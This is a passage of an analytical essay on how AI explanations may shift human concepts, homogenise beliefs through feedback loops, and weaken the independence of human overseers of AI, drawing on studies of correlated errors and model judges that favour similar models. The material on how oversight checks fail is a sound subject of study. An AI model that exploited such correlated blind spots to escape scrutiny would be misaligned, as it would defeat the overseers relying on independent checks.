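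These experiments show persuasion but not how long it lasts, because the surveys came soon after the writing. A person can change their mind about social media and still mean the same things by "social media" and "good". But an argument can also affect a category. In an example from Science News, the AI completed a participant's sentence by saying that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone who agrees may only have gained a reason to oppose the death penalty, or they may have lowered the level of suffering at which they call a punishment cruel. Researchers could test for the second change by asking whether a punishment the AI never mentioned, such as years of solitary confinement, is cruel.

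### When does a new word bring a new concept?

In Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals*, Yakura says that the change in vocabulary "can, in turn, reshape thinking, culture, and public discourse". The podcast data don't test this claim, because a speaker can switch from "explore" to "delve" and still sort topics exactly as before.

A new word is more likely to bring a new concept if a person has no equivalent for it. Poker players who learned to talk about ranges had to evaluate a whole set of possible hands before the word was useful. English speakers who picked up "delve" and "meticulous" already had "explore" and "careful". Researchers can most easily trace words to ChatGPT when it uses them in place of familiar alternatives, so the easiest words to trace are poor candidates for concept shift.

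Concepts can also change while the words stay the same. *Semantic Representations Are Updated Across the Lifespan Reflecting Diachronic Language Change* compared what people of different ages mean by words, using word associations and judgements of how closely words are related. Older people had experienced decades of earlier usage, but their word meanings mainly reflected current usage. If language models use a familiar word in a slightly unusual sense, people who read enough of their output might adopt that sense, and counting words in podcasts would not reveal the change.

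*LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people who talk to chatbots may come to believe that human minds work like language models. Someone who says a colleague "hallucinated" a meeting could be just joking with a new word. But if they also came to believe that human reasoning aims at plausible sentences more than at truth, they would expect different things from the colleague, and their concept of thinking would have changed. Nobody has yet shown that this is happening. The change would also be toward a popular idea of how language models work, which may not match how a language model represents thinking.

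There is slightly more evidence about how people see themselves. *Who Accommodates Whom* describes an experiment in which people's ratings of their own personality moved toward the traits an AI displayed, and moved further in longer conversations. The participants may have begun to understand a trait such as "outgoing" differently, but they may instead have changed their opinion of themselves or just answered in the mood of the conversation.

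### Testing words and categories separately

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to test people's categories directly, before and after months of using a language model. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. *Tailored to you* followed people over several sessions with a chatbot. They came to see it as more competent, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, but these results concern their relationship with the chatbot, not how they categorize other things.

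One suitable test is the odd-one-out task that Studdiford and colleagues used to compare models with people. It doesn't depend on anyone using a particular word, and people and models can do it in the same way. Given a lemon, an orange and a tennis ball, for example, a person who attends to what things are will reject the tennis ball, while one who attends to colour may reject the orange. Researchers could select sets of three on which a model and most people disagree, and calculate

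shift = (users' agreement with the model after − before) − (comparison group's agreement after − before).

Suppose users give the model's answer 20% of the time at first and 29% after six months, while a comparison group's rate rises from 20% to 22%. The users then shifted 9 − 2 = 7 percentage points more than the comparison group. Researchers should assign people to the groups at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot every day may already think differently from those who don't.

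A more elaborate experiment could vary a model's words and its categories independently. Suppose the loan officer's bank tries four versions of an assistant. Two call risky firms "volatile" and two call them "unstable". In each pair, one version counts seasonal businesses as risky and the other keeps them separate. After six months, the bank switches the assistants off and asks its officers to describe and sort firms they have never seen.

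If the officers have picked up only the assistant's word, their descriptions will differ depending on which version they used, but they will all sort the ice-cream stalls in much the same way. If they have picked up its category, their sorting will depend on how their version treated seasonal businesses, regardless of the word it used. The officers should also explain some of their decisions to a colleague who never used the assistant, because people sometimes keep a pact only with the partner they made it with.

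## Do small shifts add up over time and across a population?

Most experiments on concept shift last less than an hour, so they can show that a person's judgement has begun to move toward a model's, but not that it keeps moving. The claim that AI gradually reshapes concepts also depends on the effects of repeated exposure and of millions of people learning from the same few models.

### Repeating the same step

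The updating formula that Bauer and colleagues fitted to their property experts is a good starting point. Suppose each exposure to explanations closes a quarter of the gap between a person's belief and the model's. A gap of 800 euros per square metre falls to 600, then 450, then about 338. After *n* exposures it is

gap = 800 × 0.75ⁿ,

which is only about 45 euros after ten.

This continues only if the person gives every explanation the same weight, forgets nothing between exposures, and learns nothing elsewhere that corrects the belief. Small departures from these conditions change the result a lot. If the person drifts a third of the way back to the original belief between exposures, the gap eventually alternates between 400 and 533 euros. The weight will probably fall too, because an explanation seen for the tenth time contains little new information. If the weight halves each time, from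 a quarter to an eighth and so on, the gap never drops below about 462 euros.

Confirmation bias could delay the shift toward the model and then speed it up. The weights for Bauer's confident experts are 0.15 for a conflicting explanation and 0.45 for a confirming one. Suppose these weights stay fixed, and an expert thinks that a high share of Green voters subtracts 148 euros, while the model's explanation adds 652. The first exposure would move the belief to −28 and the second to +74. The explanation would then have the same sign as the belief, so the third exposure would move the belief to 334. But a confident expert might instead conclude after two contradictions that the model is poor and stop reading its explanations. A single round of exposure can't show which response is more common.

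The best measurement of a build-up comes from Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, in which people working with the biased network answered "more sad" more often over time, by about two percentage points per block of trials. This doesn't fit the formula well, since a person who closes a fixed share of the gap should move fastest at the start, and these participants barely moved in the first block. The session also ended too early to show whether the rise would level off. People who did the task alone moved the other way. Those in the initial group chose "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first block and 51.9% afterwards. The network therefore seems to have reversed a correction that people were making by themselves.

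### Many people learning from one source

If two people each move their estimates a quarter of the way toward the same model's estimate, the difference between them also shrinks by a quarter. Two estimates that start 400 euros apart will be 300 apart after one exposure and 225 after two, even if the two people never meet. This is the simplest route to homogenisation, and it may partly explain why professional Go openings narrowed.

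Whether the lost variety matters depends on what the group could have done with it. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, explored this question with a simulation of an organisation and its "code", meaning its official beliefs. A widely used AI model could play a similar part. The simulation works as follows:

- Reality has 30 features, each either +1 or −1. Fifty members start with random beliefs about the features, and the code starts with none.
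- In each round, a member who disagrees with the code about a feature adopts the code's belief with probability *p*₁.
- The code moves toward the majority view of those members who know more than it does, at a speed that depends on *p*₂.

Nobody in the simulation observes reality directly, so the code can improve only by learning from members who disagree with it and are right. In the end, everyone shares the same beliefs, some of them false. The group knows most when the code learns quickly from members and members learn slowly from the code.

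Fast learners benefit at first because the code is more accurate than the average member. But a member with *p*₁ = 0.9 gives up 90% of their disagreements with the code in a single round, which leaves the code little to learn from that member. A member with *p*₁ = 0.1 still holds about 59% of their disagreements after five rounds. March also found that a group with a mix of fast and slow learners does better than one where everyone learns at the mixed group's average speed. The slow learners contribute most of the extra knowledge, but the fast learners gain most from it, so no one has a personal reason to learn slowly.

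Homogeneity does the most harm when the world changes. In March's simulation, each feature of reality had a 2% chance of flipping per round. Once the members agreed with one another, they had no way to notice these changes, and the accuracy of the code eventually fell to chance. Replacing 10% of the members each round prevented this because the newcomers, though they knew less than the people they replaced, brought different beliefs. Recruits who already agreed with the code would have helped much less, so a profession whose students all train with the same model could benefit less from its newcomers.

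The analogy is limited because loan officers and Go players do observe reality, and a program that learns through self-play doesn't need variety among its users. March's result applies better to language models, which learn largely from what people write.

### A strategy that outlived the machines

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether a strategy discovered by a machine can persist in a human population. Their 1,155 participants chose ten moves through networks whose links added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. People tended to avoid the losses, and only one of the 600 participants in all-human populations discovered the strategy. A learning program found it after training on 1,000 networks.

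The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of them, three of the eight first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They didn't know whether they had chosen a person or a machine. They then had to solve new networks.

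In 9 of the 15 populations that had included machines, people were still using the strategy in the last generation, and in the other 6 it died out. Many players in these populations were doing more than copying moves, since around 30–50% described the strategy in their own words.

The shift therefore reached people who had never watched a machine play, and nobody needed an explanation to learn it. It was mainly a change in cue weights, as players stopped treating an early loss as a strong reason to avoid a path. But the strategy was better, and players could easily see this from their scores. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine's strategy will last if people are unlikely to find it themselves, can learn it easily and can see that it works. A model's mistakes would usually fail the last condition when people can compare results, but they might spread more easily when nobody measures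 results.

### Models that learn from the people they influenced

Companies train new language models on text and ratings from people who may have used earlier ones. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that this loop could entrench a set of beliefs while the alternatives disappear. In their formal model, one AI and *N* − 1 people try to estimate the same quantity. In every round, each person makes another noisy measurement and combines all their measurements with the AI's estimate:

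new belief = (*p* × own estimate + λ₂*q* × AI's estimate) / (*p* + λ₂*q*)

Here *p* is the precision of the person's own measurements, *q* is the confidence attached to the AI's estimate, and λ₂ is the person's trust in the AI. The AI updates its estimate in the same way from everyone's beliefs, with trust λ₁ in each person.

The problem is double counting. The AI's estimate already includes the person's earlier beliefs, but the person treats it as independent evidence. Confidence that passes from the AI to all the users and back again returns multiplied by

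(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this product is 0.5, the echo halves on each trip, and new measurements eventually outweigh it. If it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially, while the precision of real measurements grows only by a fixed amount per round. Early errors then dominate, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong value. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when trust on each side is just over 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

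How easily that threshold is reached depends on how the AI combines its users' beliefs. If the AI averages 100 people, λ₁ is 1/100 and the product equals λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The theorem also implies only that the final estimate won't be exactly right, so the error could be small.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from Reddit, and another copy played an authority that summarised their opinions and reported back to them. On all four topics, the opinions converged near one extreme. The agents received no new evidence during the simulation, and they may be easier to sway than people.

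The evidence from real use comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. For concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward after each of the three version changes they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant.

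Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence. A new version of the chatbot might attract different requests, which would change the trend without any feedback through training. The data also show what people wrote to the chatbot, so they are better evidence about words and topics than about category boundaries. A person may ask about fewer moral questions and still draw the same moral distinctions.

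The speed of retraining may matter as well. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI whose output follows its users' beliefs:

new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × weighted average of users' beliefs

If the AI is retrained quickly (ρ below a certain threshold), almost no choice of training weights reliably improves what people end up believing across different social networks and patterns of AI use. With slower retraining, some choices do. The weights matter because people talk mostly within their own group, which already gives the larger group too much influence. If one group is twice the size of the other (67% of the population) and both rely on the AI equally, the AI makes the final belief worse when the larger group gets more than 80% of the training weight.

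Both formal models represent a belief as a single number. This works for a cue weight or the position of a boundary, but neither model describes how a new category would spread.

Removing AI-written text from the training data would not fully break the loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article from it in their own words. An AI-text detector would pass the article, even though its substance came from the model.

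A similar loop can run inside a single conversation. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play a chatbot. Over 300 simulated conversations, each side's paranoia increased the other's. No people took part, so this shows how the chatbot can respond but not what a person would come to believe. If real conversations work this way, chatbots that adapt to their users could entrench different beliefs in different people rather than make their beliefs more alike.

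### When fewer people find things out for themselves

A population can also lose variety because its members stop looking for independent information. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines "knowledge collapse" as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people and of what they think is worth finding.

His simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. People can pay for a sample from the whole curve or a cheaper AI sample that omits the edges. The public's picture of the curve comes from the 100 most recent samples. After nine generations, the distance between this picture and the true curve, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.09 if the AI costs the same, 0.22 if it is 20% cheaper and 0.40 if it is 50% cheaper. The narrowing continues only if each new generation mistakes the existing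 picture for the full range of knowledge. Otherwise, the edges thin out at first, then the picture stabilises.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, concentrate on the effort people put into learning. When a programmer works out how to fix a rare bug, the fix helps only that programmer, but a public note about it helps everyone. An AI that supplies the fix removes most of the programmer's reason to investigate, and the public note never appears. The stock of general knowledge, *X*, changes as follows:

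next *X* = 1 / [*s* + 1/(*X* + *k* × effort)]

Here *k* measures how well the community pools what its members learn, and *s* measures how quickly old knowledge becomes obsolete. A smaller stock also makes effort less worthwhile, because facts about one's own case are of little use without general knowledge to interpret them. A decline in the stock can therefore lead to further decline.

In this model, knowledge can collapse completely only if effort is very sensitive to its rewards, with an elasticity above 4. This means that a 10% fall in the reward for effort would cut effort by more than a third. At lower elasticities, a more accurate AI still reduces the stock of knowledge, but not to a point from which the community can't recover. Acemoglu and colleagues derive the threshold mathematically and don't estimate the elasticity from data.

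Their main version also assumes that the AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This doesn't fit Go, where programs found openings that professionals then adopted. In an extension where AI produces some knowledge itself, the stock of general knowledge shrinks but doesn't disappear. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that the model's conclusions about stability would change if it included overlapping generations and differences in what people want. March's results support the general point that differences between people matter, since people who learn at different speeds, or who arrive with different beliefs, can keep a group from settling too early.

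The evidence is much more limited than the theory. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel, 2026) cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite evidence that people read and write fewer Wikipedia articles on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. People are evidently sharing less on these sites, but they may still be learning in private, and the figures don't show that they have begun to categorize problems the way a language model does.

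### What pushes the other way

Feedback from reality is probably the strongest check on small shifts adding up. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation of Rogers' paradox by Collins and colleagues. Copying takes less effort than learning for oneself, but its spread can leave a population no better off because copiers pass on outdated information. The paradox persists when people can also copy from an AI, but it disappears if they learn for themselves whenever a copied answer fails.

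That remedy requires people to notice failures, but they can't tell from any outcome whether they have drawn the boundary of "cruel" or "typical" in the wrong place. Small shifts therefore seem more likely to accumulate in categories that people can rarely check against outcomes.

Competing models can preserve variety if they teach different things. In the study of AI aggregation, learning improved with several local systems, each trained on the people who know most about one topic. Replacing them with one global system worsened learning on at least one topic. Competition between companies may help less than this suggests, because language models' associations with abstract words already resemble one another more than they resemble people's.

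People also have reasons to be different. In a second model, March considered competitors who care only about finishing first. The one with the better average has the advantage when there are two competitors, but when there are many, someone whose results vary more can have the best chance of winning despite a lower average. A scientist or chess player may therefore gain by trying ideas that a popular AI model rates slightly lower. Peterson's simulated people also protect rare knowledge if they notice quickly enough that it has become valuable.

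People can resist simply by avoiding a word once they have noticed it, as podcasters may have done with "delve". They may find it harder to resist a change in how they weigh cues if they don't know it has happened.

### A study that could settle it

The decisive study would follow whole groups for at least a year and regularly test their members when they aren't using AI. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside AI companies could use a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers at random. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes another useful method, the transmission chain, in which researchers track how ideas change as they pass from person to person.

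Researchers could combine these methods by recruiting 100 teams of 20 people to assess fictional business loans every week. They would assign the teams at random to five conditions:

- no AI
- one shared model that gives only scores
- the same model with explanations
- the same model with explanations, retrained every two months on the team's own judgements
- a different model for each member, with explanations

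Each model would have a planted quirk, such as treating seasonal businesses as unstable. The shared models' quirks would vary between teams, so if each team moved toward its own model, a general change in attitudes to lending couldn't explain it. Half the teams in each condition would learn which loans were repaid. Every two months, all members would sort unfamiliar firms without the AI, and a few newcomers would join and learn only from their colleagues. After a year, the researchers would remove the AI and keep testing for another six months.

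Suppose members of a team disagree with their model about 40% of seasonal firms after the first two months. If the figure then falls to 30%, then 22.5%, then 17%, small shifts are adding up much as the formula predicts. They are not adding up if it drops to 30% and stays there. The spread of answers within each team would show any homogenisation, and comparing retrained models with fixed ones would show whether the feedback loop adds anything. The newcomers' answers would show whether the shift can pass between people.

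The study would need many teams because identical conditions can lead to different outcomes. The machines' strategy persisted in nine of Brinkmann's populations and disappeared in six, so comparing just two companies, one with AI and one without, could easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

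## Does sharing a model's concepts make human oversight less independent?

A person who checks an AI's decisions adds safety only by catching the AI's mistakes, so it matters whether both go wrong on the same cases. Engineers met this problem in ordinary software. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated (recounted in Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026). One reason is that some inputs are hard for any program. Some cases are likewise hard for both people and AI, and the two could fail together more often if explanations shift people's concepts toward the AI's.

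### How often both checks miss

Suppose a bank's credit model and a loan officer screen applications separately, and each misses 10% of the bad loans. The share that both miss is

joint miss rate = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*).

*p* is the miss rate of each check, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. If *p* is 10%, both checks miss the same error 1% of the time when ρ = 0 and 5.5% of the time when ρ = 0.5 (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055).

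Dividing the formula by *p* gives the officer's miss rate on bad loans that the model has already missed, *p* + ρ(1 − *p*). This is 10% at ρ = 0 and 55% at ρ = 0.5. She catches 90% of all bad loans in both cases, so an ordinary review of her accuracy would not reveal the problem. But at ρ = 0.5 she catches fewer than half of the bad loans that the model misses, which are the ones where the bank most needs her. Her oversight independence, the degree to which her errors are unrelated to the model's, has fallen.

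Even a small correlation between human and model errors can matter. Amoei and colleagues imagine a hospital that audits 1,000 cases and finds that only the clinician is wrong in 8% of them, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.71% of cases. The correlation is only 0.10, but both are wrong about twice as often as they would be by chance.

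Reliance on AI can quickly undermine independent judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital could probably restore most of the radiologists' independent judgement by hiding the suggestions. This wouldn't work for concept shift, because a reviewer who has adopted a model's categories will still use them when she reviews a case alone.

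### How learned concepts could produce shared misses

Explanations may influence where an overseer looks. In the board-game study by Hamid and colleagues, people often overlooked the right square when it wasn't on the program's list, and Bauer's investors kept some of their new cue weights after the AI was gone. But the investors' new mistakes were not the model's, so their miss rate rose while the correlation between their errors and the model's may even have fallen. The closest measurement of lasting shared errors comes from Vicente and Matute. Their participants kept repeating the AI's mistakes after it was gone, but had seen only its labels, without explanations.

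An overseer may also adopt the model's standard of a good answer. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses "value capture" for cases where a person with rich, subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and comes to reason mainly in terms of that version. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring mostly about the step count.

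Suppose the bank's AI assistant grades credit reports out of 100, and its grades depend mostly on complete tables and a clear recommendation. The officer used to ask whether a report would help a colleague spot trouble. After a year of seeing the grades, she asks whether it would score above 90. When she checks reports the assistant wrote, she finds them excellent. She may have read every line and noticed that a report doesn't mention the owner's health, but her concept of a good report has changed, and she no longer counts that as a fault. Nguyen argues from everyday cases, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether this happens to people who oversee AI.

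Finally, an overseer may lack a concept for something the model ignores. If the credit model has no data on whether an owner's family would rescue the firm, the subject will never appear in its explanations, and the bank may drop it from its forms. The evidence for this is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. Bauer's investors relied less on agreeableness while they could see the explanations, but returned to it afterwards. An experienced officer might likewise keep asking about families. The risk seems greater for recruits who have only worked with the model, since they may never learn to ask. If the explanations are unfaithful, officers could also stop noticing factors that the model does use.

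### Groups that lose their different mistakes

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied "unique human knowledge", which is what people know that an AI does not. They recruited 458 people to sort 100 pictures, choosing among ten classes for each, such as breeds of dog. Some worked alone, and others saw the answers of an image classifier that was right about 77 of the pictures. The advice made individuals more accurate, but their choices became more alike and their unique knowledge fell.

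A later paper, *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans* by Fügener, Walzner and Gupta, fitted lines to the same data that relate people's accuracy to how certain the AI was about a picture. They imply the following accuracy for one person and for a group of ten:

| AI's certainty | One person, alone | One person, with advice | Ten people, no advice | Ten people, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
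| 30% | 53% | 46% | 80% | 45% |
| 60% | 63% | 68% | 84% | 70% |
| 90% | 72% | 91% | 89% | 95% |

Without advice, a group of ten does much better than one person, because its members make different mistakes that partly cancel out. On the pictures that the AI found hardest, ten people with advice do no better than one, because they mostly make the same mistakes, presumably the AI's. According to these lines, groups without advice do better than groups with it whenever the AI's certainty is below about 81%.

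Another group saw both the AI's answer and how certain it was. When the AI was 30% certain, ten people from this group would be right 56% of the time, which is better than 45% but far below the 80% for people without advice.

This is good evidence that AI advice can make people's errors more alike, but weaker evidence that people lost any knowledge. The participants saw the advice for every picture they sorted, so they may have kept their knowledge and not used it. The experiment therefore measured reliance on advice given without explanations. A test without the AI a week later would have shown whether any effect lasted.

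### When models judge similar models

Language models increasingly check other language models, and researchers can measure the similarity between two models more easily than between a model and a person. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used this measure:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

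The measure has to correct for chance because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

Nine models then judged whether written answers from other models were correct, without seeing the official solutions. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Similarity and scores were still correlated after accounting for accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65.

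Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations, and the researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. The results fit the worry about value capture, since a judge with the same standards as the model it checks will tend to accept the answers that those standards wrongly favour. But the judges were models, so we can only infer that a person who has learned a model's concepts would become lenient in the same way.

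People still seem to differ from models in useful ways. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' mistakes differed from models' mistakes more than the models' mistakes differed from one another. The Max Planck Society's summary of the research, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, reports that groups combining doctors and models were the most accurate. A hospital whose doctors gradually came to think like its models could lose some of that benefit.

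Researchers have measured lasting changes in how people weigh cues after seeing explanations, lasting errors that people share with a model after seeing only its answers, and the leniency models show when judging similar models. Nobody seems to have measured the whole chain, in which explanations change an overseer's concepts and that change then raises ρ when the overseer later checks work without the AI.

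### The case for learning the model's concepts

An overseer who has none of the model's concepts can't understand its decisions. Suppose the credit model refuses a firm because it belongs to the group that pays small bills early and large ones late. An officer without that category sees a healthy firm and can't tell whether the refusal reflects a real pattern or a mistake, so she will either overrule many good decisions or give up and approve every decision. A chess player who has never studied AlphaZero would have the same trouble with its quiet queen moves. Kim and colleagues argue that people have to learn models' concepts or their understanding will keep falling further behind. A framework for human oversight, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), similarly requires that overseers' knowledge and skills fit the task.

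Independent judgement does little for oversight if the person judges poorly. Someone who flips a coin makes mistakes that are unrelated to the model's, but is no use as a check. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary AI advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides when they disagree. Separate judgements usually gave better results, but they did worse than advice with explanations in three tests on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51.1% of the time.

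The general formula, for checks with different miss rates, shows how understanding and independence trade off:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose the model misses 10% of bad loans, and a loan officer who knows nothing of its concepts misses 40%. If their misses are uncorrelated, 4% of bad loans get past both. After some training in the model's concepts, the officer misses only 15%, but her misses may now correlate with the model's. If the correlation is 0.1, about 2.6% of bad loans get past both, so the training has helped. If it is 0.3, about 4.7% do, so the bank is worse off even though the officer misses far fewer bad loans on her own. The break-even correlation is about 0.23.

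In tests on AI models, better accuracy has reduced shared errors more than greater independence has. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim, using a probe to read each model's judgement from its activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly. Using probes instead of the models' written answers reduced shared errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, entirely because accuracy improved.

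A less accurate partner can still help if its mistakes differ enough from the other partner's. The Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior reports that adding people to teams of machines improved accuracy in recognising objects, even though the machines were better on average. This worked when both sides' confidence was a reliable guide to their accuracy. However, *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a level of error correlation above which no method of combining two answers by confidence can beat the better partner alone. The paper's simple formula for this level applies only when both partners perform close to chance, so it doesn't provide a target for skilled overseers.

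How much an overseer should learn therefore depends on how much each additional lesson lowers her miss rate and how much it raises the correlation. The first lessons plausibly lower the miss rate most, while the correlation keeps rising over years of shared work. If so, some training would be better than none or total immersion, but nobody has measured both effects in the same people.

### Understanding a concept without adopting it

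The trade-off would be less severe if people could understand a model's concepts without using them in their own judgement. For example, a doctor can learn that physicians once attributed fevers to an excess of blood and predict that they would have bled a certain patient, but prescribe something else because the doctor knows why the theory is wrong.

An overseer with this kind of understanding could do better than an independent one. If she knows that the credit model misjudges seasonal firms, she can examine those firms more carefully. Her misses will then tend to fall on cases that the model gets right, which makes the correlation between their misses negative. If she and the model each miss 10% of bad loans, a correlation of about −0.11 is enough to ensure that no bad loan is missed by both.

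Some experts seem able to do this, such as the grandmasters who considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it, and Shin Jinseo when he disagrees with KataGo.

But the doctor learned about bleeding as a rejected theory and never used it on patients, whereas an overseer like the officer uses the model's concepts on hundreds of files, mostly with good results. She may have nobody to tell her where they fail. Vicente and Matute found that noticing some of the AI's mistakes isn't always enough to protect a person's judgment from its influence.

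Whether sharing a model's concepts makes oversight less independent may depend on whether the person notices their own concepts changing. A person can probably keep some distance from a named category with a definition, such as "pays small bills early and large ones late", because they can ask whether it applies and whether it matters. Changes in how they weigh cues and where they draw boundaries between categories may go unnoticed, as in Glickman and Sharot's experiments, so they have no chance to reject them. This is an inference from experiments on different tasks, and no one has compared the two kinds of learning directly.

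### Recording a judgement first

A simple remedy is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's. Spillner and colleagues review one experiment in which people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI, and another in which deciding first improved the joint performance of people and AI. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) summarises a third, by Buçinca and colleagues, which tested three ways to make people think before accepting advice, including deciding first. These methods made people somewhat better at rejecting wrong advice but didn't significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked them least.

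In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 doctors, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found no overall benefit from having doctors diagnose a case before consulting an AI. Doctors who used a customised GPT-4 from the start scored 85% on average, and those who diagnosed first scored 82%, which did not differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9% better. This isn't surprising, because the AI working alone scored at least as well as either group, so more influence from it mostly helped. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how well doctors would catch the AI's mistakes.

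The trial also showed that the doctor's answer influenced the AI's, even though the researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer. Amoei and colleagues report a later check of 58 cases, in which the AI listed all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% of the time when it answered first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

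Having the officer decide before she sees the model's advice does not prevent concept shift. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's face experiment always answered before they saw the network's answer, and their first answers still drifted toward its bias. Deciding first can protect her decision on a case from the model's advice on that case, but not from what she has already absorbed from earlier advice. It also leaves a record of her first answers, which the bank can use to check whether they are moving toward the model's.

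### Arguments for and against

Miller proposes that AI systems should often stop giving recommendations. He compares two friends you might ask for help with a hard decision: Bluster, who always announces an answer and defends it, and Prudence, who asks what you are considering and then gives evidence for and against it. Miller wants AI to work like Prudence, particularly for important decisions that people have time to think about. For example, a doctor would name a possible diagnosis, and the system would list the findings for and against it.

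This would remove the single answer that people tend to fixate on, and it matches how experts seem to work, generating a few options and testing each. But Miller's article is a position paper without an experiment. He reports that only three people in an audience of more than 100 preferred Bluster, but stated preferences may not track effectiveness, since Buçinca's participants liked the more effective designs least.

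The proposal might also do little against concept shift, even if it reduces reliance, because the system still determines which facts count as evidence and how strong they are. If the credit assistant always lists balance swings and never mentions the owner's family, the officer could learn from the lists how much weight to give each cue, just as Bauer's investors did from coloured bars. A bank could lower this risk by having her write her own list of reasons before she sees the assistant's.

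### Reviewers who don't see the explanations

Berger and colleagues provide the best evidence for keeping reviewers away from the AI's output. They analysed more than 41,000 human decisions in ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting fake videos and predicting rearrest. Having a person and the AI judge each case separately, with a second person breaking ties, was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary AI advice. It was also more accurate in 11 of 16 further comparisons with AI advice that included explanations. This procedure takes more labour, because the second person had to break a tie in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

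However, when the AI was wrong, the procedure's final decision was correct about 12 percentage points less often than with ordinary advice. This is because, with only two possible answers, the voting rule overrules a wrong AI only if both people are right. If each person is right in about 60% of such cases, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right only 36% of the time. The procedure still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time, and the tie-breakers often confirmed correct answers that people who saw the AI's advice would have rejected.

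A bank that mainly wants to find the model's errors could investigate every disagreement instead of putting the separate judgements to a vote. In the same example, the first person would then flag 60% of the model's mistakes. Investigating would take more time than voting, and the bank would also investigate many cases where the model was right.

Keeping the AI's advice from reviewers helps. In the same data, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice were right about 5 percentage points less often than people who didn't. But hiding the output protects only against influence on the case at hand. A reviewer who has spent five years with the explanations will still apply what she learned from them in a blind review. To get an independent check, the bank would need some reviewers who have seldom or never worked with the system. They would be less able to understand its decisions, so the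 bank would also need others who know the system well.

### Explanations from several sources

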